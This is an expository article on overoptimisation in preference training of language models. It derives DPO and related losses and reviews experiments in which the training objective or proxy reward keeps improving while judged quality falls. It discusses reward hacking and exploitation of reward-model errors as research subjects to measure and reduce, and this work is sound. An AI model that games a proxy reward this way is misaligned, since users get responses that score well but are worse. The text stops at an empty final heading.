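# Overoptimisation in offline preference training and its parallel with reward-model exploitation

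## Preference data, reward models and exploitation during online training

In offline preference training, developers train a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. Overoptimisation occurs when, past some point, the training objective keeps improving but people, or independent judges, like the model's responses less. A similar failure, which is older and better documented, occurs in reinforcement learning when a language model exploits the errors of a separate model that scores its responses. Both kinds of training use the same data and, in theory, pursue the same objective.

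### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model first learns to predict text, usually then trains on demonstrations of good answers, and then goes through preference training. A rater reads a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. The symbol y_w denotes the preferred response and y_l the other. A preference dataset is a fixed collection of these comparisons. The model being trained is called the policy and written π(y | x), because it assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which preference training starts.

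Comparisons are a coarse signal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one widely used dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The team dropped the choices that workers had marked with the weakest degree of preference and weighted the rest equally, so the weaker preferences that remained counted as much as the strong ones. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of labels.

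To get from such labels to a numerical score, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only differences matter: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The probability reaches 100% only when the difference is infinite, a property to which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace one weakness of the methods below. The formula also presupposes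 that all responses fall into a single ranking. As Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out, people's preferences may have no such order, and then no single score per response can represent them perfectly.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it to the dataset by minimising

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

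where E is the average over the comparisons. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of two contributes 0.13 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 2.13.

### The KL-penalised objective

The second stage trains the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

maximise J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

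Here the average is over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a small β allows a large divergence.

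*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards the high-scoring responses. The updated policy then generates new responses. This is called online training because the data come from the current policy.

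### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, replaces both stages with one supervised loss on the fixed dataset. The derivation begins with the exact solution of the objective above. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

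with the sum over all possible responses. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β )

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Putting this expression for the reward back into the objective leaves

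J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

a rewriting that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, also uses. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward higher by one unit. With β = 1 the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1 the odds rise to e¹⁰, about 22,000 to one.

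The solution is hard to use directly, because Z sums over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the sum by taking the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z appears in both and cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except this difference. Substituting it into the reward-model loss, and putting the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, yields the DPO loss:

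L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ) ]

The quantity β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), called the implicit reward, serves as the reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w relative to the rejected response y_l, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The weight is largest for pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the language model could degenerate.

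They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward induces the same preferences. Azar and colleagues state that the two-stage procedure and DPO have the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model exactly minimises its loss. This equivalence does not establish how a real run reaches that policy from finite data. A DPO run evaluates its loss only at the responses in the dataset, and Tang and colleagues found that the regularisation this provides generally differs from the KL penalty.

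### The general loss and its three common forms

DPO is one member of a family of direct alignment algorithms. Write ρ for the difference of log-ratios,

ρ = log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

The general loss is then E[ f(βρ) ], where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. Tang and colleagues derive this form by treating reward modelling as binary classification, for which statisticians have many loss functions. Three of these losses correspond to well-known methods.

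| Method | f(z), with z = βρ | Behaviour once z exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic loss) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | Keeps falling towards zero and never reaches it |
| IPO (squared loss) | (z − 1)² | Rises again |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | max(0, 1 − z) | Stays at zero |

If a model can separate preferred from rejected responses perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling however wide the gap between them grows. The hinge loss stops falling once the gap reaches its target, and the squared loss rises again beyond it. With a target of 1, a gap of z = 3 gives a logistic loss of about 0.05, a hinge loss of 0 and a squared loss of 4.

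Azar and colleagues developed identity preference optimisation (IPO) by changing the objective and then deriving a loss from it. Their policy maximises the probability that a rater prefers its response, and since a probability cannot exceed one, no reward can become infinite. The method does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Papers scale its loss differently. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the strength of regularisation. Multiplying by the constant 4τ² gives (2τρ − 1)², which is the form in the table with β = 2τ. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), uses (βρ − ½)² instead. The minimiser has the same form each time, but a given β sets a target twice as large under the table's convention as under the survey's, which matters when comparing published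 settings. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies a drawback shared by all these versions, which is that the loss sets the same target gap for a pair that raters found nearly equal as for a pair with an obvious winner.

The hinge loss in the table is a later simplification of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The original method, in *SLiC-HF* (2023), combines a ranking loss with margin δ and a cross-entropy term that keeps the model near its starting point by training it on target texts.

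### Exploitation of a reward model

During online training, the reward model repeatedly scores new responses from the policy that no rater has seen. Some of these scores will be too high, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists two prevailing explanations. Reward models are unreliable outside the distribution of their training data, and they can pick up spurious correlations within it. In both cases, the score being optimised diverges from the human judgement it is a proxy for. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

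Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have had to provide an enormous number of labels, so the team simulated them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty, and recorded both scores during training. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

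To describe the gold score they used the distance d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref). The square root has a rationale, which Bai and colleagues had set out earlier that year. Near the starting point the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, whereas reward grows in proportion to the change, so reward should be roughly linear in √KL. For reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, set to zero at the start, follows

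R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak:

R′(d) = a − b log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

At its peak, the score is b times d. It falls back to its starting value when log d = a/b, where d is always e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks near d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 0.9. The gain falls to zero near d = 12.2, a divergence of about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than the untrained one. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so lowering b to 0.15 moves it to a divergence of about 106. Larger reward models also moved the peak outward in the experiments, because b shrank smoothly with their size while a stayed nearly constant.

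The formula for reinforcement learning is an empirical fit, chosen after several were tried, and it cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests its law for this method, R(d) = d(a − bd), more strictly. The law was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed at n = 60,000. The two methods peak at very different distances, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

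In this setting, a stronger KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL distance. It only made the run settle earlier, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Policy size also mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

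The downturn requires reward-model errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers from data in which longer answers were better, and keeps favouring them at lengths where the relation no longer holds. Random noise alone does not explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy.

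### How much optimisation the data can support

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple law relating these results to the number of comparisons.

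*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the gold rewards of responses as independent and normally distributed. With a KL budget of K, the gain is then at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K), and the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles this budget.

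They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, over that same range of dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two were statistically distinguishable only for the larger proxies. The theorem sets an upper limit on the gain but does not imply a decline, so it complements the hump-shaped law but does not derive it. The experiments also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and used a model as the judge, so the prediction has not yet been tested with human preferences or with policies that are updated during training.

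### A check with human labels

Bai and colleagues looked for exploitation without a simulated gold standard. They split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They then trained a policy against one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score the policy's responses. The design copies the split between training and test data in supervised learning.

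With preference models of 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. The team repeated the experiment with seven policy sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger preference models were more robust. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 reward units. A difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Responses were short, at most 32 tokens (words or word pieces).

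A widening gap between the scores is weaker evidence than a fall in quality. It shows that part of the measured gain is specific to one preference model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same interpretation. The split can also understate the problem, because two models trained on labels from the same crowdworkers may share the same mistakes, a possibility that Bai and colleagues raise. They therefore had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a later policy directly. The crowdworkers preferred the trained versions, but by clearly less than the preference model predicted. A good part of the shortfall came from a mismatch between the training prompts and the conversations that crowdworkers actually held, so that part cannot count as exploitation.

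In all these experiments, a reward model scores fresh responses. DPO removes that model, but in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues still noticed a slight drop in their dialogue model's win rate late in training. They left open whether it was overoptimisation. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues fitted the law R(d) = d(a − b log d) to offline runs of DPO, IPO and SLiC, using win rates in place of the gold score.

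## What is over-optimised when there is no separate reward model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was the reward model's score, which a DPO run does not produce. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the finite preference dataset as the proxy. Because a dataset is not a number, a usable definition of over-optimisation must also specify which quantity computed from it is supposed to improve.

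### The definition

Overoptimisation is a relation between two policies, one of which has undergone more optimisation than the other. Write P for the score on the proxy, G for the score under the gold judgement, and π₁ and π₂ for the less and the more optimised policy. Overoptimisation has occurred if

P(π₂) > P(π₁) and G(π₂) < G(π₁)

by more than measurement error. A gold score that levels off, or that rises more slowly than the proxy, does not meet this definition. A policy can also be overoptimised and still be better than the reference policy, since the comparison is with an earlier or milder stage of training.

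For the gold judgement, most researchers use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a mathematical reason for this choice. They require two things of an evaluation. If the policy and its opponent each have only one response, the score must rise with the probability that a rater prefers the policy's. If a policy is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Only evaluations of one form satisfy both requirements:

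G(π) = E[ h( p(y beats y₀ | x) ) ]

Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from the opponent, and h is any strictly increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting h to the log-odds gives the average reward, up to a constant.

Whether quality has fallen can depend on h, the function applied to win probabilities before averaging. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons on every prompt, and after further training it wins 99% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Its average win rate drops slightly, to 59.5%, but its average log-odds rise from 0.4 to 1.6. The policy is now overoptimised by win rate but much improved by log-odds, so a claim of overoptimisation needs a stated judge, opponent and scale.

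Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues use this measure because it puts different algorithms and settings on a common scale, even though online methods use more computation. Developers control the divergence indirectly, by choosing β and the number of training steps, and then estimate it from the policy's own responses. Lowering β and training for longer are different interventions, but both tend to increase the divergence, and either can take a policy past its peak.

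### Candidates for the proxy

The training loss is the most literal candidate for what is over-optimised, because the optimiser lowers it. It is the right quantity to compare with the gold judgement within a single run, but not across runs with different values of β, because β appears inside the loss. A policy whose log-ratio difference ρ is 10 has a DPO loss of 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.5, though its responses are the same in both cases. A plot of quality against KL divergence for several values of β therefore shows only that quality falls as the divergence grows, and showing that the proxy improved requires another measurement.

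The loss also doesn't measure how often the policy would write either response in a pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only the first two. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. A policy that moves to 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.41 at β = 1. A policy that moves to 20%, 2% and 78% has a lower loss, 0.10, but is much worse if the third response is bad. More generally, Zhang and Ranganath prove that an improvement in the loss of DPO or another direct alignment algorithm need not improve the win rate under any choice of h. In experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the loss and the win rate across checkpoints. They contrast this with pre-training and instruction tuning, where the loss is a better guide.

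Accuracy on pairs is easier to compare across runs, because it depends only on which response scores higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Implicit-reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy counts it as correct if the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and training cuts this factor to 10, the pair counts as correct under implicit-reward accuracy but not under ranking accuracy.

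The difference is large in practice. On one validation set, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports a ranking accuracy of 42% for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO, or 54% after adjusting for response length. Perfect optimisation of the same objective would typically have given 98% or 99%. The raw figure is low partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer text has a lower probability. Neither accuracy is a safe substitute for the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

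Unlike accuracy, the implicit reward margin, βρ, measures the size of the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. It is the log-odds of the preference label under the implicit reward. Under DPO it can keep growing after every training pair is in the right order, so it is still informative when accuracy has reached 100%. But a few extreme pairs can raise the average margin, and the margin rises whether the preferred response gains probability or just loses less than the rejected one.

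One might also average the implicit reward over the policy's own responses, as one would with an ordinary reward model. The result is

E[ β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is just the distance from the reference policy multiplied by β. It rises when the policy moves away in any direction, good or bad, and so contains no evidence about quality.

The last candidate is an explicit reward model that developers fit to the same dataset and use only for scoring, not for training the policy. It is therefore not literally what DPO over-optimises, but it helps with diagnosis and, unlike the loss or the pair accuracy, can score new responses. If the score it gives the policy's responses rises while the gold score falls, the reward model has learned the same error from the data as the policy. If both scores fall, the policy has become worse even by the standard that the reward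 model learned from the same pairs.

A separate preference model is usually a better classifier than a policy trained offline. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, separate preference models reached about 70–90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies of the same size, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. The preference models became less accurate on responses from an online policy as that policy moved away from the original data, so they are least reliable at the distances where overoptimisation is most likely.

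### Two meanings of "held-out"

A held-out result can be either accuracy on unseen pairs of responses written by other models or people, or a judgement of new responses generated by the policy. Only the second measures what users will receive. Accuracy on unseen pairs gives every pair the same weight, including pairs of responses that the policy would almost never produce, so Zhang and Ranganath reject it as an evaluation of the policy.

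Tang and colleagues evaluated the policy only on training prompts, and quality still rose and then fell. The decline therefore cannot come from a failure to generalise to unfamiliar prompts. They held out the judge instead, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model that compared the policy's new responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

In the same experiments, offline training raised the policies' accuracy on the dataset's pairs from chance to between 60% and 70%. Policies trained online with the same loss stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, while the policy is close to the reference, and move in opposite directions once it is far away.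 A developer who checks this relationship early in a run could therefore keep relying on accuracy after it has become misleading.

### Overfitting and missing counterfactuals

A model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source, and further training makes it worse on the new ones. For a preference dataset, overfitting is tested by measuring accuracy or loss on unseen pairs. Some researchers treat overfitting and overoptimisation as the same kind of failure. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, describe overfitting as the form overoptimisation takes in supervised learning.

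Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, separate the two and call overoptimisation "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon". A policy's probabilities determine which responses people will read, whereas a classifier's predictions do not affect which examples it will be given. Training may make a response common even if the dataset lacks it and so contains no evidence of what raters would have thought of it. In support, they point out that collecting new feedback during training reduces the problem. Sampling new responses without collecting feedback on them does not supply the missing evidence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, PPO sampled new responses throughout, but the reward model received no new labels and the gold score still fell.

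Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with one prompt and four possible responses, here called A to D. The dataset contains n pairs. The reference policy gives A a probability of ½, B and C a probability of 1/(2n) each, and D the remainder. There are two candidate reward functions. Both give A a reward of ½ and D a reward of 0. One gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other reverses these values. With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears anywhere in the dataset. The two functions then fit the data equally well. Suppose that B is in fact the good response and that training settles on the function that favours C. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives these results:

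| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The estimated reward is equally wrong in the last two rows. A little optimisation helps, because it shifts probability from D to A. More optimisation moves almost all the probability to C, which is worthless.

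Testing on unseen pairs would barely reveal the error when B and C are rare. With n = 1,000, only about one new pair in 500 contains either of them. The two reward functions make the same predictions on all other pairs, so the wrong one is almost exactly as accurate overall as the true one. At β = 0.05 the policy would still write C 96% of the time, so overoptimisation can be severe even when a model shows almost no overfitting.

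Huang and colleagues ask whether such failures are unavoidable, because the data lack the necessary information, or are caused by the algorithm. In their example, no algorithm could discover that B is the best response. But an algorithm could choose A, which the data cover well and whose reward of ½ is higher than the reference policy's average. The algorithm therefore causes most of the loss in the last row of the table.

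### Memorised pairs, biased labels and biased judges

Overfitting can also occur without any visible loss of quality. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the Zephyr-7B model mentioned above with supervised training on about 200,000 dialogues, then with DPO (β = 0.1) on comparisons drawn from 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had rated four responses to each prompt. They used the top-rated response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

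After one pass through the comparisons, accuracy on the training set was perfect, which the team took as a sign of strong overfitting, but two more passes improved the model. A version with one pass of DPO scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and won 86.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn questions. The final model, with three passes, scored 7.34 and 90.6%. Training could still change the model after accuracy reached 100% because the logistic loss keeps falling as margins widen.

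When the supervised stage had lasted more than one pass, however, longer DPO training lowered performance. Memorising the pairs can therefore accompany better writing but does not guarantee it. The benchmark scores might also have failed to show a decline that people would have noticed. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and scored the two benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it is biased towards models trained on its outputs and towards long answers that may be wrong.

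Biased labels can cause overoptimisation even with unlimited data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one poor, one good and one padded, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but the raters favour length and label as if the rewards were 0, 1 and 1.5. With unlimited comparisons of all three responses, DPO recovers exactly the best policy for those labels. The average true reward rises from 0.39 for the reference policy to 0.78 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.21 at β = 0.1, where the policy mostly gives the padded response. This happens without overfitting, and the data cover every response. The counterfactual account does not cover this case, because Huang and colleagues assume that labels follow the true reward, so it explains one important cause of overoptimisation but cannot serve as the definition.

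A judge with the same preference for length would not detect the decline. If it scored the padded response at 1.5, the averages for the same three policies would be 0.41, 0.86 and 1.40. A curve that never turns down is therefore weak evidence of safety if the judge and the labels come from the same source.

The choice of judge also affects what we can conclude from a decline in quality. Tang and colleagues used their golden model to relabel the whole dataset before training, so the labels agreed with the judge by design, and biased labels cannot explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human comparisons of summaries but used GPT-4 as the judge, so some of the decline they measured could come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and the raters'.

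### Whether "reward hacking" is the right term

Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for direct alignment algorithms. The term suggests a policy that exploits errors in a fixed scoring system. DPO has no such system because its implicit reward is a function of the policy and changes with every training step. The definition above avoids this problem because it refers only to a proxy, a judge and an amount of optimisation. Usage still varies, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) applies "reward hacking" to both implicit and explicit reward models.

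Removing the reward model does not remove overoptimisation. DPO trains on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss, as does imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post from March 2023, two months before DPO appeared, argued that the closest thing to reward hacking in imitation learning is overfitting to the dataset, which it considers relatively benign. A model that copies demonstrations perfectly does produce responses like the demonstrations. The argument does not extend to DPO, because a policy can reach a very low DPO loss while writing responses unlike any in the dataset.

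Soon after DPO appeared, a commenter on that post suggested that the method should completely resolve the concern about policies exploiting a reward model. The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave replied that he suspected, without much confidence, that reward hacking had become implicit and had not gone away.

The mathematics of DPO supports the first half of this hunch. For any policy π, take its implicit reward as the reward in the KL-penalised objective. The normalising constant Z then equals one, and the objective for any other policy π′ reduces to

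J(π′) = −β KL(π′ ‖ π)

Every policy maximises the KL-regularised objective for its own DPO implicit reward. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version that covers other penalties. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk by Aditya Gopalan, likewise interprets the terms of the DPO loss as reward functions that the model learns during training. With a separate reward model, developers can stop training before the policy has fully optimised the score. They cannot do this with DPO, because each update changes the implicit reward and the policy together, and the policy is always optimal for that reward at the chosen β.

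This identity cannot show that the problem persists, because it also holds for an untrained policy, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere. Whether the implicit reward has harmful errors is an empirical question. Gleave proposed studying it with the approach Gao and colleagues had used for reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues did so the following year.

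## Experiments in which the training objective improves while quality falls

In the first half of 2024, two research teams repeated Gao and colleagues' measurement on policies trained offline. One team relabelled its comparisons with a simulated gold standard, and the other kept the human labels. Both found that response quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. A third team, studying how well such policies rank responses, found that the loss on unseen comparisons was still decreasing when quality began to fall.

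### A simulated gold standard

Tang and colleagues ran the earlier experiment for their February 2024 paper on the general loss E[ f(βρ) ]. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on a public dataset of human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They relabelled the whole dataset with this model and also used it as the gold judgement. The paper gives the size of the policies as 110 million parameters, though elsewhere it gives 700 million for models of the same "large" class.

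The team compared six losses. Three were the logistic, squared and hinge losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the others were an exponential loss, a squared loss that stays at zero once the gap has reached its target, and the Savage loss, which is robust to outliers. For each loss they tried a range of values of β and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The score was the policy's win rate on 256 training prompts. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model itself, so a win rate of 50% would have been a very good result.

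As the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The six losses gave similar curves, with peaks of similar height at similar divergences. For the logistic loss, a β of about 1 gave the best results over the course of training. With β = 0.01 the policy easily moved far from the reference policy and its win rate dropped, while with β = 100 it stayed too close to do well. Results from neighbouring values of β formed a single curve, so policies at the same divergence had similar win rates regardless of β. Gao and colleagues had found much the same in reinforcement learning, where a stronger KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence.

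The two squared losses did best near β = 1, while most of the others did best near β = 10. At large β, the squared losses also kept the policy closer to the reference policy than the other losses did. A developer who switches losses but keeps the same β therefore also changes the KL budget.

The gold model supplied the labels, so label bias cannot explain this decline, but repeated training on the same comparisons might. If these runs used the batch size of 32 that the paper gives for its other summarisation experiments, 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 comparisons. The dataset contains roughly 92,000, so each policy would have trained on every comparison about seven times, and memorisation could account for part of the decline.

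Tang and colleagues also trained policies on the original human labels and used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to compare 2,000 of their summaries with those of the reference policy. All the losses reached similar peak win rates, with β between 0.1 and 1. The win rate fell more sharply when β was too large, which kept the policy too close to the reference, than when β was too small, which let it move too far away. This test therefore adds little support for the decline seen in the simulation.

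### A single pass through human comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues followed in June 2024 with a larger set of experiments, presented that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They used 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train models with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They first trained each model to write summaries by supervised training, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC at one of seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations of size, loss and β. Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data, in batches of 128 comparisons.

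To measure quality, they had each policy write a summary for each of 256 held-out prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then chose between each summary and the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because language models used as judges tend to favour an answer because of its position.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. Quality also rose and fell within individual runs. With a weak penalty, most policies were at their best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. That is about 180 training steps, or 23,000 comparisons. The learning rate took the first 150 steps to reach its full value, so these policies peaked very soon afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues scored only a few checkpoints in each run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

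Because the decline begins within a single pass over the data, when every comparison is still new to the policy, repeated training on the same pairs cannot have caused it. A mismatch between the judge and the labels could still explain the decline here, but not in the simulated experiment, where repetition may have had an effect. Neither explanation alone can therefore account for both declines.

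At the same β, the model with 1 billion parameters moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, scored lower, and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The model with 6.9 billion parameters gained more for a given divergence and declined less. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the divergence at which quality peaked, while larger reward models increased it. The two results are compatible because a policy trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward, so making the policy larger changes the reward model too.

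IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO or SLiC and generally reached lower divergences at the same β. With the largest model, it showed little or no decline. This agrees with the argument by Azar and colleagues that the logistic loss enforces the KL constraint poorly, but a simpler explanation is that IPO's policies may not have diverged far enough to reach the decline. In the simulated experiment, the squared loss followed the same curve as the other losses, but more slowly when β was large. SLiC's loss also has a finite target gap, yet SLiC behaved much like DPO, so overoptimisation cannot be due only to the logistic loss continuing to fall as the gap widens.

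With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/256), or about 3 percentage points. If the errors at two checkpoints are independent, a drop of less than about 9 points between them could be due to chance. The evidence for a decline is therefore that the pattern recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β, rather than the result of any one run. This recurrence does not rule out bias in the judge, since a bias specific to GPT-4 would shift the results of every run in the same direction.

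A length penalty did not remove the decline, and the win rate still rose and then fell when the team measured distance with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They found similar trends when they repeated the experiment with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues instead of Reddit summaries. The effect is therefore not limited to Pythia or to summaries, though GPT-4 was again the judge.

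### How well Gao's law fits

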